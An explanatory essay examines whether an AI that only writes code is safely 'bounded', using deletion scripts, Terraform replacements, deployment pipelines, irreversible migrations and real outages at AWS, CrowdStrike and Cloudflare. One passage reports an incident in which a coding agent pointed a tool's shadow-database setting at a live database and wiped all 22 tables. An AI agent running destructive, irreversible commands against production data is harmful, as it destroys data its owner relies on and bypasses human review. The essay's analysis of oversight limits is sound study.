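# Executed programs as actions: is writing code only making an artifact?

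## What lies between a program's text and its effects?

A computer program is a list of instructions written in a formal language, and programmers keep it in files like any other text. The text does nothing until a computer runs it. A running program can send an email, pay an invoice, delete a database or shut down a few thousand machines. Software engineers usually don't need to decide whether their job is to produce the text or the effects.

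In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the difference matters more. Much of the worry there is about planners. A planner is a person or system that chooses what to do by predicting the consequences of the options and comparing them, and a capable planner with bad goals could do a great deal of damage. One reassuring claim is that an AI confined to writing software isn't in that position. It produces files, and files do nothing. On this view the AI works in a bounded domain, much as a chess program does, and the people who decide to run its code are the ones steering outcomes in the world. (There is a parallel dispute over AI that only gives answers.)

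If the claim is right, it covers a lot of current AI work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, credits its AI model, Claude, with more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also gives no figure for how much of the code goes without human changes into production, meaning the live systems that real users, data and money depend on. That figure would be the most informative about the code's effects.

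### From file to change

The artifact is what the programmer produces, here the program text considered apart from what happens when it runs. The outcome is the state of the world after the program has run, including effects nobody asked for. Programmers have long worried about the gap between a program's text and its execution. Mills (1972), in *Mathematical Foundations for Structured Programming*, credited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with tools for "mentally connecting the static text of a program with the dynamic process it invokes".

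A small clean-up script shows what has to happen between a program's text and its effects. It is written in Python and is meant to delete customer accounts that nobody has logged into for two years.

```python
import os, psycopg
db = psycopg.connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
gone = db.execute("DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < now() - interval '2 years'")
print(gone.rowcount, "accounts deleted")
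db.commit()
```

The first line loads ready-made code for communicating with a database. The second connects to a database, using the address and password in the settings of whatever computer runs the script. The third sends the deletion command, the fourth prints a count, and the fifth makes the deletion permanent.

To run the script, someone or something starts the Python interpreter, a program that translates the text and carries out its instructions. For languages such as C, a compiler translates the whole text into machine instructions beforehand. Either way, the result is a process, a running program with its own share of the computer's memory. *Program and Code* describes the steps from compiling through loading to initialization as fully automatic on modern computers. An architect's drawing needs builders, who may notice mistakes in it, whereas the script needs only a start command.

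A process can do arithmetic in its own memory and change almost nothing outside it. To reach a file, a screen or a network, it has to make a request to the operating system, which controls the machine's hardware and shares it among programs. Line two of the script leads to a request for a network connection to the database server, which may be in another country. From then on, the script also makes requests to that server.

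The operating system then checks whether the process may open the connection. The database server checks the password and, when the deletion command arrives, whether the user may delete rows from the accounts table. If not, the server returns an error and the script stops at line three, with every account intact. If the user has permission, the server carries out the deletion provisionally, and after line five the accounts are gone for everybody. If the script's machine loses power between lines three and five, the server discards the deletion.

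In control engineering, an actuator is the part of a system that turns a signal into a physical change, such as the motor that opens a valve. A program that runs with the power to change something outside itself does the same job in software, so it is useful to call it an actuator too. A deletion script stored in a file becomes an actuator only when it runs with permission to delete.

The claim that files do nothing is true of the first step in this example. A computer can finish the whole sequence in well under a second, and no later step requires a person to look at anything.

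### What the text leaves open

The five lines omit three facts that determine the outcome: what starts the program, what credentials it runs with, and what state its environment is in.

A person can start the script by typing a command. A deployment pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release a code change to production, can also start it. The script can also run as a scheduled job, such as every night at two, or in response to an event, such as the arrival of a new file. The text is the same in each case, but the amount of human attention differs. Someone who types the command is probably watching the screen, while a nightly job can keep running after its author has left the company.

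Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that services use to identify a process and determine what it may do. The script refers to them only by the name `DATABASE_URL`, and its author may never see the value. A read-only password prevents the script from changing the database, while the database owner's password lets it make every change its author intended, as well as any the author wrote by mistake.

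The state is what the database contains when the program runs. It includes how many accounts there are, whether the login dates are accurate, and which other records depend on the accounts. The author usually has some picture of the state and writes the code to fit it.

The same five lines could appear in three places. In the first, they are printed as a textbook exercise. There the script has no trigger, credentials or database, so it can mislead a student but can't delete anything.

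Next, the programmer runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without reaching production or the open internet. The address in the settings points to a test database with 200 invented accounts, of which 31 are more than two years stale. The script deletes those 31 and prints the number. This changes a real database, but nobody depends on it, and the programmer throws it away after getting some evidence that the command works.

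In production, the script runs every night with the owner's password against four million accounts. For a year it does what everyone wants. Then the company launches a phone app that, through an oversight, never updates the `last_login` column. Two years after the launch, the script begins deleting customers who switched to the app when it came out and have used it ever since. If the database is set up to delete a customer's orders along with the account, it deletes those too, although the word "orders" appears nowhere in the script. The script logs the number of accounts deleted. Testing in the sandbox did not reveal the problem because the invented customers there had accurate login dates.

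This gives the bounded-domain claim some support. The text was identical in all three places, so the outcome can't be a property of the text alone. Someone other than the author may have supplied the schedule and the password, so responsibility for an outcome can be spread over several people. But it would be odd to conclude that the author was concerned only with a text. Line three is an instruction to delete some of the customers in a named table, and nobody would write it without expecting that a database with customers in it and a working password would exist somewhere.

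### Lehman's three classes

Some programs have little to do with the world, and the bounded-domain claim looks much more plausible for those. The computer scientist Meir Lehman, who had studied how IBM produced software in the late 1960s, wanted to know why programs in use never seem to be finished. His *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) gave the standard way to tell the two kinds of program apart, by sorting programs according to what it takes for them to be correct.

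An S-program has a specification that completely defines what it should do, so its answer is either correct or not. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) gives the examples of finding the lowest common multiple of two whole numbers and solving the eight queens puzzle, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*, Lehman and Ramil compare the specification to a contract. Once the program satisfies the specification, the supplier has met the contract, even if the customer finds the results useless. A disappointed customer needs a new specification and therefore, by definition, a new program.

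P-programs are approximate solutions to real problems. Chess, the usual example, has exact rules and an exact method of perfect play, which is to list every game that could follow from the current position, assume that both sides always choose their best move, and work backwards. But the list is far too long for any computer, so a practical chess program has to approximate this method, and it is judged by how well it plays. If it plays badly, programmers have to change it, even though the problem is the same.

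The boundaries of this class are a bit unclear, even in Lehman's own work. In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) set it aside because they could mostly fold it into the other two classes, but their paper on related areas keeps it because chess programs fit nowhere else.

Lehman describes E-programs as programs that "mechanise a human or societal activity". The E stands for embedded, though Lehman and Ramil later tied it to evolution. Examples include operating systems, inventory management, stock trading and most of the systems that businesses rely on. Lehman argues that such a program becomes "a part of the world it models".

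A fairly concrete example is a shop's stock-ordering program that predicts next week's sales from past sales and orders goods to match. Suppose it orders too little milk and the shelf is empty by Thursday. Recorded sales for the week are low, so the program predicts low sales again and orders even less. The sales figures now partly reflect the program's own orders, not just what customers wanted. To write the program well, a programmer has to include the effects of those orders in its model of the shop. Lehman wrote that an E-program contains, at least conceptually, elements that model "the consequences of its execution".

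People also adapt. Staff learn to override the order before a holiday, suppliers change their delivery days, and customers come to expect full shelves. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, say that developing, installing and using a system changes its operating domain, "which it influences, and, to some extent, controls".

No specification can therefore settle whether an E-program is correct. The stock-ordering program might follow its written formula perfectly and still leave the shop without milk. Lehman allowed that an E-program can be formally correct but useless, or can violate its specification and still serve its users well enough. He judged it by "the detailed behavior of the program under operational conditions". Good work on this kind of software depends on the outcome, so its author has to think about what the program will do to the shop.

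This is a problem for the claim that writing software is a bounded domain, but it doesn't refute it, because predicting consequences is only part of what a planner does. A planner also compares options by their consequences and picks one, while a programmer may be carrying out somebody else's choice. Lehman's classes are also loosely defined. The 2001 paper concedes that the definitions of S and E need to be more precise, and the E class had widened over the years to include any program that addresses a real-world problem or activity, so it isn't surprising that most important software falls inside it. His related "laws" of software evolution also drew criticism, partly because they were initially based on data from a single IBM operating system, but the distinction between meeting a specification and working in use doesn't depend on that data.

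In *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution*, Lehman and Ramil argue that any specification leaves out most of the world and treats what it leaves out as irrelevant. That may be reasonable at the time, but the world changes, and sooner or later something the specification left out starts to matter. They conclude that the behaviour of E-programs is inherently uncertain and that nobody can guarantee it will stay acceptable. The clean-up script went wrong in this way, because the phone app did not exist when its author wrote it.

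The script also shows that a program's class depends on where it runs. In a textbook exercise, "delete the rows whose date is more than two years old" is a complete specification, and the five-line script is an S-program that satisfies it. Lehman thought that programmers could always divide a large program into fully specified parts like this, which Lehman and Ramil call the "bricks" of bigger systems. But they add that once a system is operating, its bricks also operate in the real world and take on the characteristics of E-programs. The script still meets its specification exactly when it starts deleting active customers.

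## How do infrastructure code and deployment pipelines turn an edit into a change in the world?

Much of the code that manages a company's servers describes what should exist and contains no commands. A separate tool works out which commands would bring that about. A one-line edit can therefore delete a database even though nobody wrote an instruction to delete it.

Infrastructure as code is the practice of describing servers, networks and databases in files, which a tool reads to create, change or delete the real things. Companies often rent these resources from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which accepts requests from programs over the internet. Terraform, from the software company HashiCorp, is a widely used tool for this.

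### Plan and apply

Terraform works with a configuration, a state file and the real resources. Programmers write the configuration, which describes what should exist. This part of one describes a database of customer records:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t3.medium"
  allocated_storage = 100
}
```

The first line gives the type of resource and a label, `customers`, for referring to it elsewhere in the configuration. The next three lines specify the database software, the machine size and about 100 gigabytes of storage. A working version would also need a username and password.

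Terraform uses the state file, its record of what exists, mainly to match each block of configuration to a real resource. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server that has the label `foo` in the configuration and the identifier `i-abcd1234` at AWS. A company may have dozens of databases, and without this record Terraform couldn't determine which of them the block above describes. The real resources are at AWS, where people and other programs can change them without going through Terraform.

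After editing the configuration, a programmer runs `terraform plan`. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that Terraform first reads the real resources to update its record, then compares the record with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the resources match. Nothing at AWS has changed yet. The programmer then runs `terraform apply`, which makes a new plan, displays it, waits for a person to type "yes" and sends the requests to AWS. *Planning Behaviors*, a set of notes for Terraform's developers, makes planning before applying a design rule for any action with externally visible side effects.

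Human confirmation is optional, though. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* notes that users can switch it off, and that they can also save a plan to a file for `apply` to carry out later. HashiCorp calls the saved plan a "runnable artifact", which is apt because the file lists changes to the world that one command will make.

If the programmer removes the database block from the configuration, Terraform plans to destroy the database, because the state file still lists it. In most programming languages, removing code that nothing else uses has no effect. The state file also records which resources depend on which, because Terraform has no other way to work out a safe order for the deletions once the text is gone.

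The `terraform plan` command derives one set of actions from the differences it finds and doesn't compare that set with alternatives, so Terraform isn't a planner in the AI safety sense. The person making the edit has to consider whether anybody still needs the database, because Terraform has no information about that.

### How one added line deletes a database

Now suppose an auditor tells the company to encrypt its customer data. The programmer adds a line to the block, `storage_encrypted = true`, and runs `terraform plan`. Shortened, and with an invented identifier, the output looks like this:

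```
  # aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
      ~ id                = "db-7Q2M" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (52 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The first line names the database that must be replaced. The symbol `-/+` on the second line means that Terraform will destroy the resource and then create a new one. A `~` marks a value that will be different afterwards, such as the identifier. Terraform can't show the new identifier because AWS hasn't created the new database yet. The fourth line shows that turning encryption on forces the replacement, and the line below it counts the settings that stay the same. The summary at the bottom counts one addition, one destruction and zero changes, although the programmer probably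 thought of the edit as a change to a database.

According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, which covers its managed database service, customers can encrypt a database only when they create it. The Terraform plug-in for AWS therefore marks such settings `ForceNew`, which, according to HashiCorp's *ForceNew*, means that changing the value destroys the resource and creates a new one. Changing the same setting in CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure tool, also requires replacing the database. CloudFormation creates the new database before deleting the old one, but AWS warns customers that unless they take a snapshot (a saved copy) first, "you lose the data".

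The new database would be encrypted and the right size, but it would be empty. It would still match the configuration perfectly, because the configuration describes the database and not the customer data in it. Lehman's point about specifications applies unusually clearly here, since the text leaves out what the company cares about most.

AWS describes ways to keep the data. The programmer can take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it and create a new database from the copy, or have AWS run an encrypted version alongside the old database before switching over. Both methods require somebody to know beforehand that adding the line isn't enough.

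In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user added this line to an existing database and was alarmed that the plan would destroy it. Terraform stopped only because the user had earlier added `prevent_destroy`, a setting that blocks any plan to destroy the resource. The same block contained `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which stops the plug-in from taking a final copy of the database before deleting it.

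Another thread, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, is more worrying because the edit had nothing to do with the database. A team made a minor change, and the plan showed the database being destroyed and recreated. This was a development system, with production due to follow on the Monday. The only clue the user could find was encryption changing from false to true. The team had created the database from an unencrypted snapshot, but its configuration specified encryption. The thread doesn't confirm that this mismatch was the cause, but it would fit, because a plan covers every difference between the configuration and the real resources, including those that predate the latest edit.

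Renaming can have the same result. A programmer might change the label `customers` to `clients` everywhere in the configuration. In an ordinary program, a consistent renaming doesn't change behaviour, but Terraform uses the label to match the configuration to its state file. HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains that, by default, Terraform treats the new label as an instruction to destroy the old resource and create a new one. The programmer can prevent this by adding a `moved` block, which records that both labels refer to the same resource. HashiCorp strongly recommends keeping these blocks permanently, because if one is deleted, anyone who hasn't yet updated may get a plan to delete the resource.

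In all of these cases, the plan showed the destruction before it happened, which is an advantage over the clean-up script only if someone reads and understands the plan.

### Drift and control loops

The real resources can also change while the configuration stays the same. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* defines drift as a difference between the infrastructure's real state and the state in the configuration. Suppose an engineer doubles the size of an overloaded server using AWS's website. The next day, a colleague edits something unrelated and runs Terraform, whose plan includes shrinking the server back to the size in the file. If the colleague types "yes" without noticing this, the overload returns.

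A Terraform plan, which previews an edit's effects, can also go out of date. HashiCorp warns that other changes made in the meantime may give the edit a different effect, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. For large companies, reading the current state of every resource is slow. At 0.3 seconds per request, 10,000 resources take 50 minutes one at a time, or five minutes with the ten parallel operations that Terraform allows by default. Cloud providers also limit how many requests a customer may send. HashiCorp says that larger users therefore often skip reading the resources and treat the stored record as accurate, so their plans can miss differences between the record and the real infrastructure.

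Terraform acts only when a person or another program starts it. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, works continuously. Its controllers are loops that repeatedly compare the desired state with the current one and act on any difference. The Kubernetes documentation compares them to a thermostat, which keeps switching the heating on and off long after someone has set the temperature.

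If the configuration specifies three copies of a web server and one machine fails, a controller starts a replacement copy on another machine. If an engineer shuts down a copy by hand, the controller replaces that too. It may still be doing this months after someone typed the number 3. One controller's changes can also trigger another controller, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state. An edit to this kind of file sets a target, and the software keeps acting on the world until someone changes the target or turns the software off.

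### From a merge to every user

For a company's own applications, a deployment pipeline usually delivers edits to users. Suppose a programmer at an online shop with ten million users rewrites part of the checkout page. A colleague reads the new code, then clicks a button that merges it into the shared version everyone works from and starts the pipeline.

A build server first turns the code into a package that the shop's servers can run. The pipeline then runs the automated tests and stops if any fail. If they all pass, it installs the new version on a few servers and directs 1% of users to them. Engineers call this a canary release. For the next half hour, monitoring software compares the error rate among those users with the rate among everybody else. If the new version does noticeably worse, the pipeline rolls back to the earlier version. Otherwise it extends the release to 10% of users,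 then half, then all.

The number of people a fault affects is the number of users multiplied by the share who have the new version and the share of those who trigger the fault. If the new page fails for one user in 20, the 1% release affects 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5,000 people, and a full release affects 500,000. With automatic rollback, the company loses half an hour of orders from 5,000 people, which it can survive.

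Rare faults are harder to catch. If the page fails for one user in 100,000, the full release affects 100 people, but the 1% release affects only one on average. The chance that it affects nobody is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%, and a single failure would be hard to notice among the ordinary errors. Slow faults like the one in the clean-up script also go undetected, because companies don't monitor a canary release for two years.

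The last human act in this pipeline is clicking the merge button. After that, a comparison of error rates determines whether ten million people get the new code. A company can move the last human act later by requiring a person to approve each stage, as many do for risky changes. With Terraform, the last human act is typing "yes", or merging the change if a pipeline runs `apply` with confirmation off. With Kubernetes, it may have happened months before the system acts.

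The bounded-domain claim depends on people deciding to run the AI's code. In a pipeline like this one, a reviewer does decide, but the same click accepts the text and runs it in production. A reviewer who sees the job as checking whether the code is well written still releases it to the public by approving it.

### AWS, October 2025

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that manages DNS, the system that translates internet names into numeric addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically.

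AWS had divided this work between two components. The DNS Planner monitors the machines that distribute incoming traffic and periodically writes a plan that lists which of those machines each name should point to. The DNS Enactor applies the plans. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor for reliability, and the trouble involved two of them, called A and B here.

Enactor A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many more plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of the newer ones to every name. B then began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At about the same moment, A reached DynamoDB's main regional name and, without repeating its check, which was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one. B's clean-up then deleted the old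 plan while it was in use, removing all the addresses for that name. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

HashiCorp's warning about out-of-date plans applies here, except that software had replaced the person who was supposed to check again. AWS attributes the failure to a latent defect and an unlikely sequence of timings, and mentions no edit or command that night that set off the sequence. The last human act must have come earlier, when engineers deployed the automation with the defect in it.

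The engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 AM, but by then other automated systems had begun to fail. The software that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its connections to so many of them at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new virtual machines started without working network connections, so health checks failed on healthy equipment and the automation took it out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 AM by turning off automatic failover. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 PM, about fourteen and a half hours after it started. During that time, some people phoning companies that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

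AWS responded by disabling the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protections against incorrect plans.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a serious fault can stop the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out an update to the Windows version "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crashed millions of Windows devices around the world. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and Mac computers were not affected because they don't use the updated file, Channel File 291.

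The update contained no new program. A channel file holds patterns that describe suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike's engineers create through a graphical interface. The sensor's Content Interpreter reads the file and compares the patterns with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that this material "is configuration data; it is not code".

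The patterns for one type of attack had 21 fields, but the sensor gave the interpreter only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every earlier file had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. One of the two new patterns had a specific criterion in that field. The next time Windows sent the relevant kind of notification, the interpreter tried to read a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed the machine.

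CrowdStrike had tested this part of the sensor, but all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked the new file and found nothing wrong, because it relied on a definition that specified 21 values. Several earlier files had also worked on customers' machines.

CrowdStrike's distinction between data and code has some merit, because the file couldn't express arbitrary instructions and the faulty code was in the interpreter, which customers had installed months before. But a Python script is also a text file that does nothing until an interpreter reads it. The patterns in a channel file have a much narrower range of intended effects than a Python script, but their unintended effects depend on the interpreter and where it runs. CrowdStrike's own glossary (2024) compares channel files to instruction manuals that "tell the sensors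 how to work". A rule that let an AI edit configuration files but not code would have permitted this update.

A staged release would have worked better against this failure than against any other here, because the crash was obvious and came quickly. A first stage of 1% would have exposed 10,000 of every million machines. CrowdStrike concluded that each such update should go out in stages. It added a canary test followed by successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each step and a rollback if problems appear. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive updates. These files are meant to detect new attacks quickly, however, and staging delays that protection, most of all for machines in the last group.

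## Why can't restoring the old code undo a database migration or a scheduled job?

When a release goes wrong, programmers usually roll back to an earlier version of the code or configuration. This works well for a bug in a web page, because the next visitor gets the old page. They can do this because a version control system, usually Git, stores every version of their files that they commit. But Git covers only those files, not the customers' orders or the money in the company's bank account, and a running program can change both. Restoring the earlier text therefore can't always undo what a program did, which makes the bounded-domain claim less reassuring.

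### A column that comes back empty

A migration is a script that changes the structure or contents of a live database. Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, keeps migrations as dated files next to the rest of the code and runs each new one in order. Suppose a shop has a table of 50 million customers with a column called `phone`. The website stopped displaying phone numbers last year, so a programmer decides to tidy up:

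```ruby
class RemovePhoneFromCustomers < ActiveRecord::Migration[8.1]
  def up
    remove_column :customers, :phone
  end

  def down
    add_column :customers, :phone, :string
  end
end
```

The `up` part makes the change, and the `down` part is meant to undo it. The pipeline runs `up` on Tuesday afternoon, and it finishes almost at once. In a test on PostgreSQL, a database system, Postgres Weekly's *Why Dropping a Column does not Reclaim Disk Space?* recorded about 31 seconds to add the data and about 20 milliseconds to drop the column. Dropping is this quick because PostgreSQL only hides the column and reuses the space later. The old values may stay on the disk for a while, but no ordinary command will retrieve them.

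On Wednesday the couriers complain. The warehouse program that prints the delivery labels was still reading the `phone` column. The programmer reverts the commit, so the files are identical to Monday's, and the pipeline releases them. The database doesn't change, so the column is still missing and the label program still fails. The revert has also removed the migration file, which contained the `down` part.

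The programmer retrieves the file and runs `down`. The table has a `phone` column again and the label program stops failing, but all 50 million entries are empty. The script couldn't have restored the phone numbers, because at 12 characters each they came to 600 million characters, and the script has fewer than 200. *Irreversible Rails Migrations* explains that programmers normally include the column's type when they remove it, so that Rails can roll back. But the type (`:string`, meaning text) only lets Rails recreate an empty column.

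According to the Ruby on Rails guide, running `up` and then `down` only has to leave the database's structure unchanged. In one example that changes the contents, the `up` part sets the price of every product to "free", and the `down` part replaces "free" with "original_price". That is presumably a placeholder, but no fixed text would restore the old prices, because the script doesn't contain them. The `down` part would also overwrite the price of any product that was free to begin with. For migrations that destroy data, the guide suggests a `down` part that stops with an error message.

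If the shop has a backup from Monday night, it can recover most of the numbers. Restoring the whole backup would erase Tuesday's orders, so an engineer would load it on a separate machine and copy the one column across. Any number a customer changed on Tuesday morning is still lost. The recovery depends on an earlier copy of the data, which the code's history doesn't contain.

In July 2026, a loss of this kind was caused by a coding agent, an AI system that writes code, runs it, reads the results and continues. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had given the agent, Claude Opus 5, access to the live database of a personal project. While repairing the database's structure, the agent ran a comparison command from the toolmaker Prisma and supplied the live database's address as the "shadow database". Prisma's *About the shadow database* defines this as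 a second, temporary database for detecting problems. Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) explains that Prisma's tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, then replays the project's migrations in it.

The tool therefore emptied the live database and rebuilt it from text. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the reset affected all 22 tables. Two of them were not recreated even as empty tables, because the migration files were out of date and omitted them. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, the developer said the whole incident took ten minutes. Most of the content was recoverable or could be rebuilt from backups and other copies. Madden, who writes for Prisma, blames tools more than agents for such accidents. Prisma has a commercial interest in that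 view, since it is advertising a new version without shadow databases, but a comparison command that can silently empty a database is hard to defend.

### Locks

A migration that destroys no data can still do harm while it runs. Databases use locks to stop operations from interfering with each other. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*, commands that change a table's structure take the strictest kind of lock unless the manual notes otherwise. PostgreSQL lists this as the only lock that blocks plain reads.

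Twenty milliseconds of that would be harmless, but the migration first has to wait for every operation already using the table. Suppose an analyst has just started a ten-minute report on all 50 million customers. The migration waits for the report, and every later request to the table waits behind the migration. If the website sends the table 500 requests a second, 300,000 will have queued or failed by the time the report finishes, and the shop will have been down for ten minutes.

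The script in *How to drop a column* avoids this by timing out if it can't get the lock within 50 milliseconds and retrying up to 1,000 times. That doesn't help when the change itself is slow. For example, PostgreSQL ordinarily scans the whole table for missing values before making a column compulsory. In either case, reverting the commit won't bring back customers who have already shopped elsewhere.

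### Expand and contract

Engineers use a method called expand and contract to keep a change to a live database reversible for as long as possible. Santos, in *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)*, credits the idea to Joshua Kerievsky and says it was explained in a talk in 2010. The method is necessary because code and database can't change at the same instant, as Barnett points out in *Backward compatible database changes*, and a migration on a large table may take more than a day. During a staged release, old and new versions of the code also run side by side, so the database has to work with both.

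Suppose the shop still has its phone numbers and wants to store them in a standard international format. The old `phone` column contains whatever customers typed, such as "0161 496 0000 (ask for Maria)". The new column, `phone_intl`, should contain "+441614960000".

1. Add the new column and allow it to be empty. The existing code ignores it and carries on as before.
2. Release code that writes each new or changed number to both columns but still reads only the old one.
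3. Copy the old rows, converting 50 million numbers to the new format.
4. Release code that reads the new column and still writes to both.
5. Release code that doesn't use the old column at all.
6. Remove the old column.

Each release has to reach every server before the next step begins, because servers running different versions can make the old and new columns differ. In *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database*, Neubauer and Datta (2026) describe how, while the code from step 2 is rolling out, a server with the new version might save a number in both columns and a server with the old version might then change it in only one. Their copying script in step 3 therefore looks for rows where the columns differ, as well as rows where the new column is empty. Removing the old column in step 5 can also break code that doesn't need it, because a Prisma query that doesn't name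 the columns it needs reads all of them.

The copying in step 3 requires judgement. Prisma's *Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes* gives the example of splitting full names into first and last names. A script would probably handle "John Smith" correctly but might not handle "Juan Carlos Ferdinand Garcia". If the shop's script misreads some numbers, the programmers can correct it and run it again, because the originals are still in the old column.

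Going back is easy through step 3, since the live site still relies on the old column. After step 4 the programmers can still restore the previous code, but Prisma warns that this may be the first point where doing so loses data. For instance, if the site has started asking customers for their country, the old column has nowhere to store the answer. After step 5 the old column falls further out of date every day, and somebody would have to copy the newer numbers back into it before the old code could use it.

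Step 6 is the point of no return. The request to ask for Maria now exists only in backups, and "no rollback can resurrect the data a dropped column held", as Neubauer and Datta put it. Releasing the code from step 4 again would make things worse, because it would try to write to a column that isn't there. (A rollback at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 also added to the damage.)

PlanetScale's *How to make different types of schema changes* rates removing an unused column as low risk, since the only danger is that somebody needs the data later. But it is hard to be sure that a column is unused. Barnett suggests renaming a column before deleting it, so that any forgotten program that still uses it fails with an error while the data is still there. In the first example, the couriers would still have complained, but the programmer could have fixed the problem by changing the name back.

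The command that removes the column is the same whether it runs first or sixth, so a reviewer who sees only that line can't tell whether it will do routine cleanup or delete 50 million phone numbers.

### Jobs that run while nobody is watching

Somebody is usually present when a migration runs, but a scheduled job, like the nightly clean-up script, runs while its author is away. Restoring the job's old code prevents the next run from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't unsend the emails that last night's run sent.

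Scheduled jobs also crash and get restarted, so programmers try to make them idempotent, which means that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Setting a price to £10 is idempotent, but raising it by £10 isn't. Idempotence is also useful in migrations. PostgreSQL's command for adding a column has an option to do nothing if the column already exists, and Madden describes how Prisma's newer migrations skip any operation whose result is already in place.

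Payments are harder. This job runs every night and pays the shop's suppliers:

```python
for inv in invoices_due():
    bank.pay(inv.supplier, inv.amount)
    mark_as_paid(inv.id)
```

The first line goes through the invoices with the status "due". For each one, the second line sends a payment request to the bank, and the third changes the status to "paid" in the shop's own database. One night, the bank accepts the £8,400 payment for the 240th of 600 invoices, but the machine crashes before the third line runs. When the job starts again, it skips the first 239 invoices because their status is "paid". The 240th is still "due", so the supplier gets another £8,400.

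Swapping the last two lines doesn't solve the problem. A crash between them would then leave the invoice marked "paid" and the supplier without the money. The clean-up script from earlier was safe against such a crash because a single database handled the whole deletion and could discard it. Here, one of the two changes happens at the bank, and the shop's database can't reverse it.

The solution is to give each payment a unique key:

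```python
    bank.pay(inv.supplier, inv.amount, key=f"invoice-{inv.id}")
```

The bank records the keys it receives. When the restarted job resends the request for invoice 240, the bank finds the key, moves no money and returns the result of the first request. The job then changes the status to "paid" and goes on to invoice 241. This works only if the bank supports such keys and keeps them long enough.

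The choice of key also matters. If the job generated a random key on every run, the bank would treat the second request as a new payment. If the job used the supplier's name as the key, the bank would treat next month's invoice as a repeat and never pay it. The programmer has to decide what counts as the same payment, and that depends on the shop's dealings with its suppliers.

Idempotence protects only against repetition. If the invoice was for the wrong amount, an idempotent job still pays that amount once, and somebody has to ask the supplier for the money back. Dropping a column is also idempotent if the command allows for the column already being gone, but the first run still deletes the data.

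### Cloudflare, November 2025

A scheduled job can also go wrong without any change to its code. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, much of that network stopped working, and visitors to its customers' sites got error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a job that ran every five minutes and a change to something the job relied on.

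The job produced a "feature file" for Cloudflare's bot detection, a machine learning model that estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program. The file lists the traits the model should consider. To build it, the job asked a database for the columns of a particular table:

```sql
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' ORDER BY name;
```

The query specifies the table but not its database. This made no difference while the job's account could see only one database, `default`. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the permissions so that accounts could also see the underlying tables in a second database. They wanted finer control over queries, so that one bad query couldn't affect other users. The same query now returned the columns from both databases, and the job wrote the duplicates into the file.

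Cloudflare's system sent the file to every machine in the network, as it did every few minutes. The software on those machines had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use, and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, but doesn't explain how the count went from about 60 to over 200.) The first errors reached customers at 11:28. On an older version of the software, requests still went through, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

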